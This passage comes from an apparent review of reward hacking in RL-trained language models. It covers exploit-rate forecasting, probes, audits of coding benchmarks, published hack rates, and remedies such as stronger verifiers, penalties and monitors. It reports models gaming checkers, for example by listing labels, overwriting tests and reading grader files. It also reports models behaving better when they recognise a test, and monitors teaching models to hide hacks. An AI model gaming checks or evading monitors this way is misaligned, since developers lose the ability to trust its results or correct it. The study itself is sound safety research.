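The proposal came from a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b, the donor model. The researchers fine-tuned the donor on problems from the ten test types, each followed by an exploit with no reasoning in between. When they let the donor reason before answering, it still wrote an exploit about 34% of the time, usually after reasoning about how to fool the verifier. They placed the opening words of this reasoning at the start of the studied model's reasoning and let that model continue. The weight is the probability of the opening under the studied model divided by its probability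 under the donor.

Because the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, the donor's reasoning stayed close to what GPT-OSS would naturally write. At the first checkpoint, the donor's five-word openings led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to exploits in only 0.5% and were several hundred thousand times less likely under the studied model.

The table compares the importance sampling estimates with rates from plain sampling, which used up to 64 outputs per problem.

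| Checkpoint | Importance sampling estimate | Rate from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The measured rate at the first checkpoint is uncertain because it is based on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, is 8,000 times the estimate. The late estimates above 1 are impossible as probabilities and presumably come from a few samples with very large weights.

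The researchers found the reason by searching the reasoning behind the exploits from plain sampling for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in 62.5% of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, compared with only 16.7% of the 192 at checkpoint 44. Early exploits mostly came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code with the right flaw, while the donor's openings covered only deliberate exploits. The estimate in the numerical example failed in the same way, because nearly all the probability lay with the normal openings.

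Importance sampling can therefore falsely reassure a developer. Showing that a run is safe requires an upper limit on the exploit rate, but a proposal distribution that misses the main route to an exploit gives something closer to a lower limit. A forecast based on prior probability mass has to include accidental exploits as well as deliberate ones.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI tried to predict which exploit types would eventually exceed a rate of 10% from the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints. Exploitation emerged in six of the 16 test cases. Across all pairings of these six with the other ten, the emerging case had the larger slope in 90% of pairs with two checkpoints and in all pairs with three. With three checkpoints, slopes from an unrelated donor's openings gave the correct ranking in 82% of pairs, and slopes from Claude's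 openings did little better than chance.

EleutherAI warns that this was an easy task. All six emerging cases came from the model trained on exploits, while eight of the other ten came from control training on unrelated data. Only 12 of the 60 pairs compared two exploit types within the same model. A developer would need to know whether a given reinforcement learning run will lead to hacking, and the experiment did not test this.

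### Asking the model about the verifier

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) look for warning signs in what a model understands about the verifier rather than in the exploits it writes. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with GRPO on programming contest problems, using incomplete tests that had the same three kinds of loophole as Anthropic's environments. They measured true success with a complete test suite.

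At each checkpoint, the model answered three questions about each program in a fixed set that included known hacks: whether the program solved the task, whether the verifier would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers earned at least 4.

The model first learned to judge correctness, crossing the researchers' threshold at about step 27. It could predict the verifier's verdict by step 47 and explain the exploits by step 103. Hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% only at step 164, about 40 steps after the probe score passed 0.35.

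Hack rates also rise during training, so the score might only track hacking that has already begun. To check this, the researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before step 164 by current hack rate and by probe score. The table shows each group's average hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
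| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that rarely hacked but had a high probe score went on to hack more than a model that already hacked often but had a low score. The probe score therefore carried information about later hacking that the current hacking rate did not. This evidence is weaker than it would be from 200 independent checkpoints, because neighboring checkpoints in a run resemble each other. The researchers also chose the 0.35 threshold to describe these runs, not to predict new ones.

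In another experiment, they switched to the complete tests at about step 180. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, while the probe score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the faulty tests 80 steps later, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run. It may have returned faster because the knowledge persisted, or because the exploit still appeared in 3% of outputs and didn't need to be rediscovered.

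These results agree with EleutherAI's on how hacking develops. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of the known hacks as correct solutions. At step 200, it treated only 14% that way and acknowledged in 74% of cases that the program was wrong. Because the probe measures what the model has learned during training, it can warn of hacking during a run but can't forecast it from the base model. It also doesn't estimate the rate of a very rare exploit. A hack rate just under 5% is low for this experiment, but 100 samples would almost certainly reveal it.

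### Extrapolating from the largest probabilities

Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a given behavior, and a small audit may miss the worst ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the worst prompt in a large set from the worst prompts in a small one. For each audited prompt they measure p, the probability that the model shows the behavior, and convert it to a score:

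ψ = −log(−log p)

They then fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above it, and extend the line to larger sets. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. For example, suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so −log p shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third again at each step, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

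Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models. They audited 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some were very far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the straight line.

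The method assumes that the most extreme prompts follow the same line as the ten that determine it. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the audited ones and that the model stays the same. A developer preparing a training run can make the distributions match by auditing a random sample of the training set. But training changes the model from the start, so the forecast covers only the base model.

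Extrapolation also needs estimated probabilities to start from. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This doesn't work for an exploit that a model can write in many ways. When they did sample, they drew 100 outputs per prompt, or 500 if fewer than ten prompts had produced a hit. If no prompt produces a hit, there is nothing to extrapolate. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the missing probabilities with importance sampling, which would bring back the problem of routes that the proposal distribution misses.

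### Exploits that nobody has listed

All the methods that can detect events too rare for plain sampling need a description of what to look for. Yang and colleagues need a check for the event and a signal that guides the search towards it. EleutherAI's donor needs examples of the exploit, and Beigi and colleagues' score depends on a collection of known hacks. Wu and Hilton also tested methods that estimate a probability from the model's internal activations without finding a single example. These methods still require a precise definition of the event, and they were less accurate than importance sampling in Wu and Hilton's tests.

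Plain sampling can cover unlisted exploits if the developer has a second, better verifier. Any output that passes the training verifier but fails the better one counts as a hit, even if nobody anticipated how it passed. With no hits in n samples, the combined rate of accepted errors that the better verifier can detect is below 3/n. Exploits that pass both verifiers still go undetected.

Lists of known exploits may also become less complete as models improve. Lyu and colleagues caution that larger models may find tricks outside the 14 kinds their detectors recognize. Even if each such exploit is extremely rare, together they could matter. A thousand exploits, each with a probability of one in ten million, would together appear in about one output in 10,000. An audit of 10,000 samples would have a 37% chance of containing none, while a run of 640,000 outputs would contain about 64.

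## Observations of released models and deployed test suites

Developers train models on test suites and environments that nobody designed as experiments. Audits of these suites show which wrong outputs real verifiers accept, and tests of released models show how often these models exploit a checker after training. This evidence is closer to practice than experiments with planted loopholes, but it almost never includes results for the model before reinforcement learning.

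### What deployed tests accept

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, a language model read the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct patch, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the patches and counted a task as hackable if at least one passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct patch on some input. In the last column, a task counts as hackable only if the difference appears on an input that the bug report describes.

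| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable by the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the correct patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

In an earlier version of the audit, the first figure was 28.6%, about the rate that Gupta and Joshi cite. Rajan lowered it after finding that on three tasks the only "exploits" that passed were the correct fix. In R2E-Gym, a suite built for training, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks were hackable.

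A task is hackable if at least one wrong patch passes, no matter how unlikely a model is to write that patch without being asked to cheat. The audit therefore shows that many tasks accept wrong patches, but it doesn't measure the prior probability of those patches.

Rajan also looked for signs of hacking in 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. Their pass rate was 28.6 points higher on the 28 tasks that the attacker, Sonnet 5.5, had hacked than on other tasks of the same difficulty. But all 28 were among the 32 tasks for which the attacker had found any passing patch, and the gap for those 32 was almost the same, at 27.1 points. Most of the difference therefore reflects how easy the tasks are to pass by any means. Rajan still found a modest excess in the pass rate on hackable tasks (p = 0.014) after combining three attack runs and comparing those tasks only with others that the attacker could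 pass.

### Wrong fixes that tests have already rewarded

The error share q can be measured more directly from training data. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, fine-tuned it on 5,016 recorded attempts at tasks from the SWE-smith suite, each kept because its patch passed the tests. The training set is therefore the output of whichever model made the attempts, conditioned on acceptance. Rajan ran samples of the rewarded patches from this and two other public training sets alongside the correct fixes, and had language models judge whether the differences between them mattered.

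| Training set | Patches checked | Wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

The first two samples left out patches identical to the correct fix. Counting those as right would lower the rates to roughly 6.4% and 4.6%. A second model also reviewed the SWE-smith patches. The rate is 6.4% if both reviewers must call a patch wrong, or 10.5% if either one is enough. No person labelled any of the patches.

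Seven of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces were incomplete or broke something else. The other two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work, so a patch could pass without addressing the bug. The SWE-smith set also contained exploits that looked deliberate, including patches that detected the test's inputs.

On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, one-shot attacks succeeded on 8% of the tasks, but Rajan confirmed only 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models as wrong. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits used different models and attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from what they count as wrong. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so 0.9% is a lower bound.

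Deployed tests also reject correct work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, another training suite, and concluded that the tests reject correct fixes on 1,091 of them, or 48%. On 128 of those tasks, the two families of models that performed the audit still disagreed after a debate. Rejecting correct fixes raises the share of passing outputs that are wrong. If 7% of passing patches on a task are wrong and the tests start rejecting half of the correct ones, that share rises to about 13%.

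### Two DeepSeek models with the same base

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. The workspace offered shortcuts, such as files containing information meant for the grader. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took shortcuts most often, in 13.9% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never took one.

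DeepSeek-V3, which shares its pretrained base with R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek trained V3 further, mostly on example answers, but made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base. The 95% intervals, 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero, are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning made shortcuts much more common, or changed little while training on example answers made them rarer in V3. The first would be true if the base model takes shortcuts 0.6% of the time, and the second if it takes them 14% of the time. Thaman did not test the base model, and describes the comparison as observational because the two training procedures differ in more than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has published the base model's weights, so others could run the test. The base model might seldom finish such long jobs, so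 the test would need to measure the share of shortcuts among the jobs it did finish.

V3 had too few exploits to support Thaman's further claim that the gap appears in all four task families. Each family had ten instances of six steps, so one exploit would be about 1.7% of a family's 60 steps. V3's reported rates by family range from 0.4% to 0.8%, so they cannot be simple proportions of 60 steps.

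The exploit rate also differs from the share of attempts with wrong answers, because an attempt can be both correct and an exploit. OpenAI's o3, for example, once copied the right answer from a file meant for the grader. Thaman scores correctness separately by recomputing the right answer outside the workspace.

Every model exploited shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks, where the honest solution was longer but the shortcuts were unchanged. The rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9% for V3, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Conditioning predicts more exploits where honest success is rarer, but models might also come across more shortcuts because they spend longer on hard tasks.

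### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, measured an exploit and true success on the same outputs. Each task describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound, and the model must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, since a list of names would then fail while a real rule would still work.

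Each model attempted 1,000 tasks once. The table covers the 250 hardest. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows what share of the answers that passed the weak verifier were only lists.

| Model | Real rules | Lists of labels | Error share q |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 24% |
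| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 96% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 58% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o, never listed labels in 8,000 answers. The researchers conclude that the behavior is specific to RLVR, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. RLVR is also not sufficient to produce the behavior, since OLMo-3 32B and the smaller OLMo-3 7B were both trained with it and never listed labels.

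OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B but for longer, listed labels on 13 of the 1,000 tasks, while OLMo-3 32B did so on none. This is the closest these released models come to a before-and-after comparison. But zero in 1,000 is compatible with an average rate of up to 0.3%, and on a task that a model almost never solves, a rate far below that would be enough for lists to make up nearly all accepted answers. Longer training could therefore have produced the lists by selection alone.

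GPT-5 mini's results complicate any comparison with a base model. Its weights are the same at every effort setting, yet it produced no lists at low effort and many at high effort. A developer who measured the base model with a smaller reasoning budget than training allows could miss the exploit.

In a controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of an OLMo-3 7B checkpoint for about 500 steps, one with the weak verifier as the reward and one with the renaming check. With the weak verifier, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The weak verifier's score then kept climbing while the renaming check's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero, so the weak verifier caused the exploit. The exploit's late start resembles the delays for rare words in Prime Intellect's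 runs, but Helff and colleagues do not report how often the checkpoint listed labels before training.

### Rates that laboratories and testers publish

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it stopped changing its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them. That figure includes broken and misconfigured tasks and counts environments rather than outputs, so it is not a rate of hacking.

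Anthropic then deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. The post *training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Anthropic researchers, calls this a plausible proxy for a training run without the company's usual prevention work. The model learned to hack, and in simulations it also attacked other systems to complete its task. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found a similar spread from hacking to other misconduct.

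Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training, and it misbehaved less. The DeepSeek models lack this kind of comparison, but it covers the later misconduct, not the exploits. Anthropic's post does not give the earlier model's exploit rate in the 80 environments. In those that models had hacked during ordinary training, the rate must at some point have been high enough for sampling to find the exploit.

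Other published rates use different denominators, which makes them hard to compare. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, collects several:

- METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks.
- Anthropic found 18 cases in which the same model tried to recover the answers to a benchmark, and 16 of them failed.
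- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved a known solution.

Only the Cursor figure is a share of passing outputs. A retrieved repair may well be correct, and it counts as an accepted error only if the model was supposed to work out the repair itself. Most of the attempts in the Anthropic count failed, so training would not reinforce them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that many of o3's attempts also failed.

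In the newest figures, rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan defines reward hacking broadly and counts crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, even if no verifier is fooled.

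The rate for a single model can vary widely too. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after the tester added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls these results tentative. If they hold up, a low rate in a recognizable test may be weak evidence of how the model behaves during training or in use.

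### The missing base-model rate

Suppose a laboratory reports that its trained model passes a task in 60% of attempts and that 12% of all attempts are accepted exploits. The error share is then 20%. Write P₀ and q₀ for the pass rate and error share before training, and P₁ and q₁ for the same quantities afterwards. The increase in accepted exploits has two parts:

P₁q₁ − P₀q₀ = (P₁ − P₀) · q₀ + P₁ · (q₁ − q₀)

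The first part, selection, is the increase that would occur if the model passed more often and the mix of passing outputs stayed the same. The second part is the change in the mix. Two possible base models, each passing 5% of the time, show how much depends on q₀.

| Accepted exploits before training | q₀ | Increase from selection | Increase from a changed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of attempts | 20% | 11 points | 0 |
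| 0.05% of attempts | 1% | 0.55 points | 11.4 points |

The laboratory would report the same thing in both cases. Zhang makes a similar point about internal signs of hacking. If such a signal increases during training, the model may have learned a new tendency, or training may have selected for one it already had. Distinguishing the two requires samples from the starting model on the same tasks with the same verifier.

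To make the split possible, a laboratory would have to publish the pass rate and the error share for each task, both before and after reinforcement learning, under the same prompts, tools and reasoning budget. Per-task figures are needed because an average over tasks also shifts when a model starts to pass hard tasks. The laboratory would also need to state how many samples it drew, so that readers can tell what a count of zero rules out, and which checkpoint it treated as the base model, because an earlier round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning may already have made the exploit common.

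Even with these numbers, a changed mix could mean that reinforcement favored a rare exploit over competing ones or that training on other tasks made it more likely. Measuring checkpoints and recording which exploits earned reward, and when, would help distinguish these explanations. Laboratories already examine such checkpoints. OpenAI's alignment blog reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about what the grader will reward without special prompting.

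Laboratories would also have to disclose what they changed during training. Anthropic repaired environments and discarded part of a run when it saw hacking, so a low hacking rate in its released models could reflect those interventions as much as a low starting rate.

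## Training with an imperfect verifier

Anthropic's environment repairs are one of many ways to limit what an imperfect verifier rewards, and most of these remedies act on a single ratio. At the conditioned optimum, the odds that a passing output is wrong are

q / (1 − q) = (1 − p)f / (pt)

where p is the base model's accuracy on the prompt, and f and t are the verifier's false-positive and true-positive rates. With p = 1%, f = 2% and t = 1, the odds are about 2 to 1, so q is 66%. Halving f halves the odds, and doubling p very nearly does. A stricter verifier that starts rejecting half of the right answers doubles them.

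The rule predicts ordinary bugs reasonably well, but developers should remove any exploit that works on many prompts, even if its share is small.

### Fewer wrong outputs that pass

Stronger tests lower f, and a developer doesn't have to strengthen all of them. In Zhang's MBPP runs, the same 13 tasks were among the 20 worst sources of accepted errors for every random seed. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of the reward that went to programs failing the extra tests.

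New tests can also lower t. When Rajan had language models write tests to repair hackable tasks, 61.9% of the tests rejected the correct patch. A repair that halves both f and t leaves the odds unchanged. An automated loop that ran each repair before accepting it did better, fixing 9 of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60.

For exploits that tamper with the checker, the best fix is to put the checker out of the model's reach. *Countdown-Code* recommends making the test files read-only and comparing files before and after each attempt. In Thaman's benchmark, hardened graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. The benchmark tested finished models, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from training against the hardened graders.

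A developer can also search for false positives before training begins. Ray does this with fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs to see which ones it mishandles. Ray's tool starts from tasks with known answers and generates outputs that contain common mistakes and tricks. It then runs each output through a lax verifier and a strict one. Any output that passes only the lax verifier may be a false positive.

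Verifiers with deliberately planted bugs passed 83% of the wrong outputs in mathematics, 56% in code and 87% in tool calls, which are structured requests to another program. Ray then added fixes one at a time. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. Checking for contradictory answers made no difference, and reading numbers more strictly eliminated the remaining false positives. In code, refusing to count printed text as a result cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

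Ray warns that a stricter checker can reject right answers, although a small trial with existing checkers did not show this. The trial used 100 mathematics outputs, 60 of them wrong. The open-source checker math-verify passed ten wrong outputs that contained the right number but did not present it as the final answer. A stricter checker passed none of these and still accepted all 40 right outputs. However, it could parse only 76% of the outputs, against 90% for math-verify, so it might reject right answers in formats that the trial did not include.

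Ray generated the outputs from templates and did not train a language model, so none of these rates estimates f for a real model. Fuzzing shows which kinds of incorrect output the verifier accepts. To learn how much they matter, a developer has to sample from the base model and count how often it produces them.

### A second check

Running a second verifier on the outputs that pass the first one multiplies the odds by

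(fraction of accepted errors it passes) / (fraction of accepted right answers it passes)

If the second check removes 90% of accepted errors and 1% of right answers, this factor is 0.1 / 0.99, or about 0.1. The odds in the example fall from 1.98 to 0.2, and q falls from 66% to about 17%.

Both fractions must be measured on outputs that passed the first verifier. A second judge might catch 90% of wrong answers in general but only 40% of those the first judge accepted. The odds would then fall only to 1.2, and q to 55%. Judges often seem to miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models acting as judges provided about as much independent evidence as two.

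Training continues to reward the errors that the second check misses. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject phrases known to fool it. Across ten training runs, the mean number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judge prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the hardened judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

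Adding a different kind of check is therefore better than adding another of the same kind. For example, Helff and colleagues' renaming check catches answers that merely list trains because it tests for a property that only a real rule has.

### Penalties and monitors

A developer can reduce the reward for a hack instead of rejecting it outright. *Countdown-Code* tried this on the version of Qwen2.5-7B that learned to hack after fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions. Subtracting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the usual reward of 1 kept hacking below 20%, and true success continued to improve. Larger penalties worked better. They also reduced cheating on ordinary programming problems. Among outputs that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

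Detection was easy in this puzzle because every hack changes a file. In most environments a monitor has to judge whether an output is a hack, and it will make mistakes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested such monitors with Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems whose tests the model could overwrite, using ten random seeds per condition. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a much larger language model that read the output.

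With a simple penalty for flagged outputs, most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained against the language-model judge finished only slightly more accurate than before training, and those trained against the probe finished slightly less accurate. Both did worse than a model trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. The simulated monitors worked as well as the real ones or better, even when they were less accurate. As with verifiers, random mistakes average out over training, unlike consistent blind spots. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide its hacks rather than stop hacking.

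A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment did suppress hacking. A developer who can do a few trial runs without a monitor could use the hacks that appear in them to build a better monitor.

Even random mistakes can leave hacking worthwhile. In this environment a program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing. If a penalty of 3 cancels the reward for passing and the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the average reward for a hack is

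0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earned about 1.25, because the model solved about 35% of the problems when hacking broke out. Their figure follows if a false alarm also deducts 3 points from an honest attempt, successful or not. An honest attempt at a problem that the model solves with probability s then earns 0.2 + 3s on average. Hacking still earns more wherever s is below 20%. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1, less than an honest attempt earns at any value of s, but false alarms would then deduct more from honest attempts.

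A developer could avoid punishing honest outputs by leaving flagged outputs out of the update. Hacks that the monitor catches then earn no reward, but the model isn't trained against them either. Hacks that the monitor misses still earn full reward, so on average the updates continue to favor hacking.

### Prompts that the model can hardly solve

Raising p lowers the odds without any change to the verifier. Accepted errors outnumber accepted right answers when (1 − p)f is greater than pt, which is the same as

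p < f / (t + f)

With f = 2% and t = 1, the break-even accuracy is about 2%. Keeping q to no more than 10% means odds of at most 1 to 9, which requires an accuracy of at least 15%.

Real training sets can fall below break-even. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often simple checks passed wrong outputs from Qwen3-4B before reinforcement learning. For the programming problems in TACO, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, the check was each problem's public tests. For the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, the check covered only format and basic constraints. The checks never reject a right answer, so t = 1. The base accuracy and break-even columns follow from the other two.

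| Task set | Wrong outputs that pass (f) | Base accuracy (p) | Break-even accuracy | Error share (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 12% | 6% | 11% | 64.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 11% | 25% | 10% | 24.0% |
| CodeContests | 9% | 25% | 8% | 20.7% |
| ZebraLogic | 65% | 19% | 39% | 73.0% |

These are averages, so even LiveCodeBench and CodeContests probably contain many individual problems below break-even.

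Training on a prompt below break-even can still raise true success, because conditioning helps whenever t is greater than f. On the prompt with 1% accuracy, it raises the share of right answers to 34%. But it also adds about two accepted errors for every right answer, because both grow by the same factor. In general, the number of accepted errors added per right answer added equals the odds that an accepted answer is wrong. If an accepted error does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, training on a prompt is worthwhile only if those odds are below 1 to 4, which means q is below 20%.

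Dropping every prompt that fails such a test would remove many of the hard tasks, which may be the ones the developer most wants the model to learn. Reducing f on those prompts is better if feasible. If f is 0.2% instead of 2%, break-even accuracy falls to about 0.2%, and a prompt the model solves 1% of the time has a q of 17%.

Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems reduced hacking in practice, both with and without a monitor. A developer might therefore postpone the hard prompts until training on easier ones has raised the model's accuracy. But this puts the hard prompts together late in the run, which may be one reason hacking took over early in Deng and colleagues' easy-first runs.

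Orders chosen with the simulator nearly doubled the time before hacking took over, on average, compared with a random order, an easy-first order, and two orders that placed the problems most prone to hacking early or late. The simulator also ranks problems by how strongly a rewarded hack on each one encourages hacking on others, so a developer can inspect the worst ones before training. To use the simulator, the developer first needs several smaller runs in the same environment. Reordering only delays hacking, so someone still has to stop the run before hacking takes over.

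A sensible compromise is to periodically remeasure accuracy on the hard prompts, add each prompt once its accuracy passes the developer's threshold, and mix it with easier prompts. Nobody has yet tested this schedule.

### A cleaner starting model

Filtering the fine-tuning data by true success removes demonstrated exploits before reinforcement learning can amplify them. In *Countdown-Code*, this gave the highest true success of all the remedies. Filtering needs an accurate check of correctness only once, on a fixed set of solutions, whereas the penalties need a detector that runs on every output throughout training. But filtering cannot remove exploits that the model learned in pretraining or can discover for itself, as two of the off-the-shelf models did.

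Changing the prompt takes less effort than adding penalties but had worse side effects. *Countdown-Code* tried two instructions that prohibited changes to the tests, and both reduced hacking faster than the penalties did. However, true success levelled off near 40% with the milder instruction and fell to zero with the stricter one, a failure that a developer tracking only the hack rate would have missed.

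Inoculation prompting does the opposite by telling the model to use the exploit during training. The developer then removes this instruction, hoping that the model will associate hacking with it and not hack without it. This worked in *Countdown-Code*, where hacking almost disappeared once the instruction was gone. But the method makes hacking more likely during training, so much of the reward goes to outputs that teach the model nothing about the task. True task success fell early in training and recovered only partly.

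A stronger KL penalty cannot replace these measures, because it reduces accepted errors and accepted right answers in the same proportion. It can keep the model closer to the base model's mix of passing outputs, which is useful if training would otherwise drift towards an exploit, but at best it keeps q near its starting value.

### What the training record cannot reveal

All the remedies that lower q use some knowledge about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer who wants a guarantee needs such knowledge. They consider a complete record of training, with every prompt, output, verdict, probability and gradient, but no other information about which outputs are correct. They assume the verifier passes every correct output.

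The same training run can be judged against two answer keys, one that marks every output the verifier accepts as correct and one that marks some of them as wrong. The verifier, starting model and random seed are the same in both cases, so at every step the model samples the same output, receives the same verdict and makes the same update. The two training records are therefore identical. A detector of verifier errors that sees only the record must give the same answer for both keys, so it is wrong for one of them.

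Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong isn't enough to identify them. For any accepted output, there are two answer keys that fit the record and include some accepted errors, but the output is correct under one key and wrong under the other. Any detector has at least a 50% chance of mislabelling that output under one of the keys.

The same reasoning limits what a developer can do about accepted errors. Suppose an update makes them less likely without making right answers less likely. If the labels were exchanged, so that the accepted errors counted as right and the right answers counted as errors, the record would be the same. The developer would therefore make the same update, which would now make right answers less likely. So no method that relies on the record alone can guarantee a reduction in accepted errors without risking a reduction in right answers. This includes regularization,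 which uses only the model and the verifier.

Some attempts to find hacks may still succeed despite these results. Anyone who knows that rewriting the tests cannot solve the task can rule out many of the possible answer keys. Ordinary bugs may have no such telltale feature, so someone has to check the outputs.

### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues also propose a way to use such checks. An audit reveals whether an accepted output is really right. Let a be the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of the audited errors, and let r be the direction that most increases the pass rate. The correction added to each update is

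−λ · [ a − ( a · r / ‖r‖² ) · r ]

where λ sets its strength. Moving against a makes the audited errors less likely. On its own, this could also make right answers less likely, because both depend on the same parameters. The part in brackets removes the component of a that lies along r, so the correction does not immediately change how fast the pass rate is growing. Since all passing outputs are either right or accepted errors, any probability that the correction takes from the errors goes to right answers.

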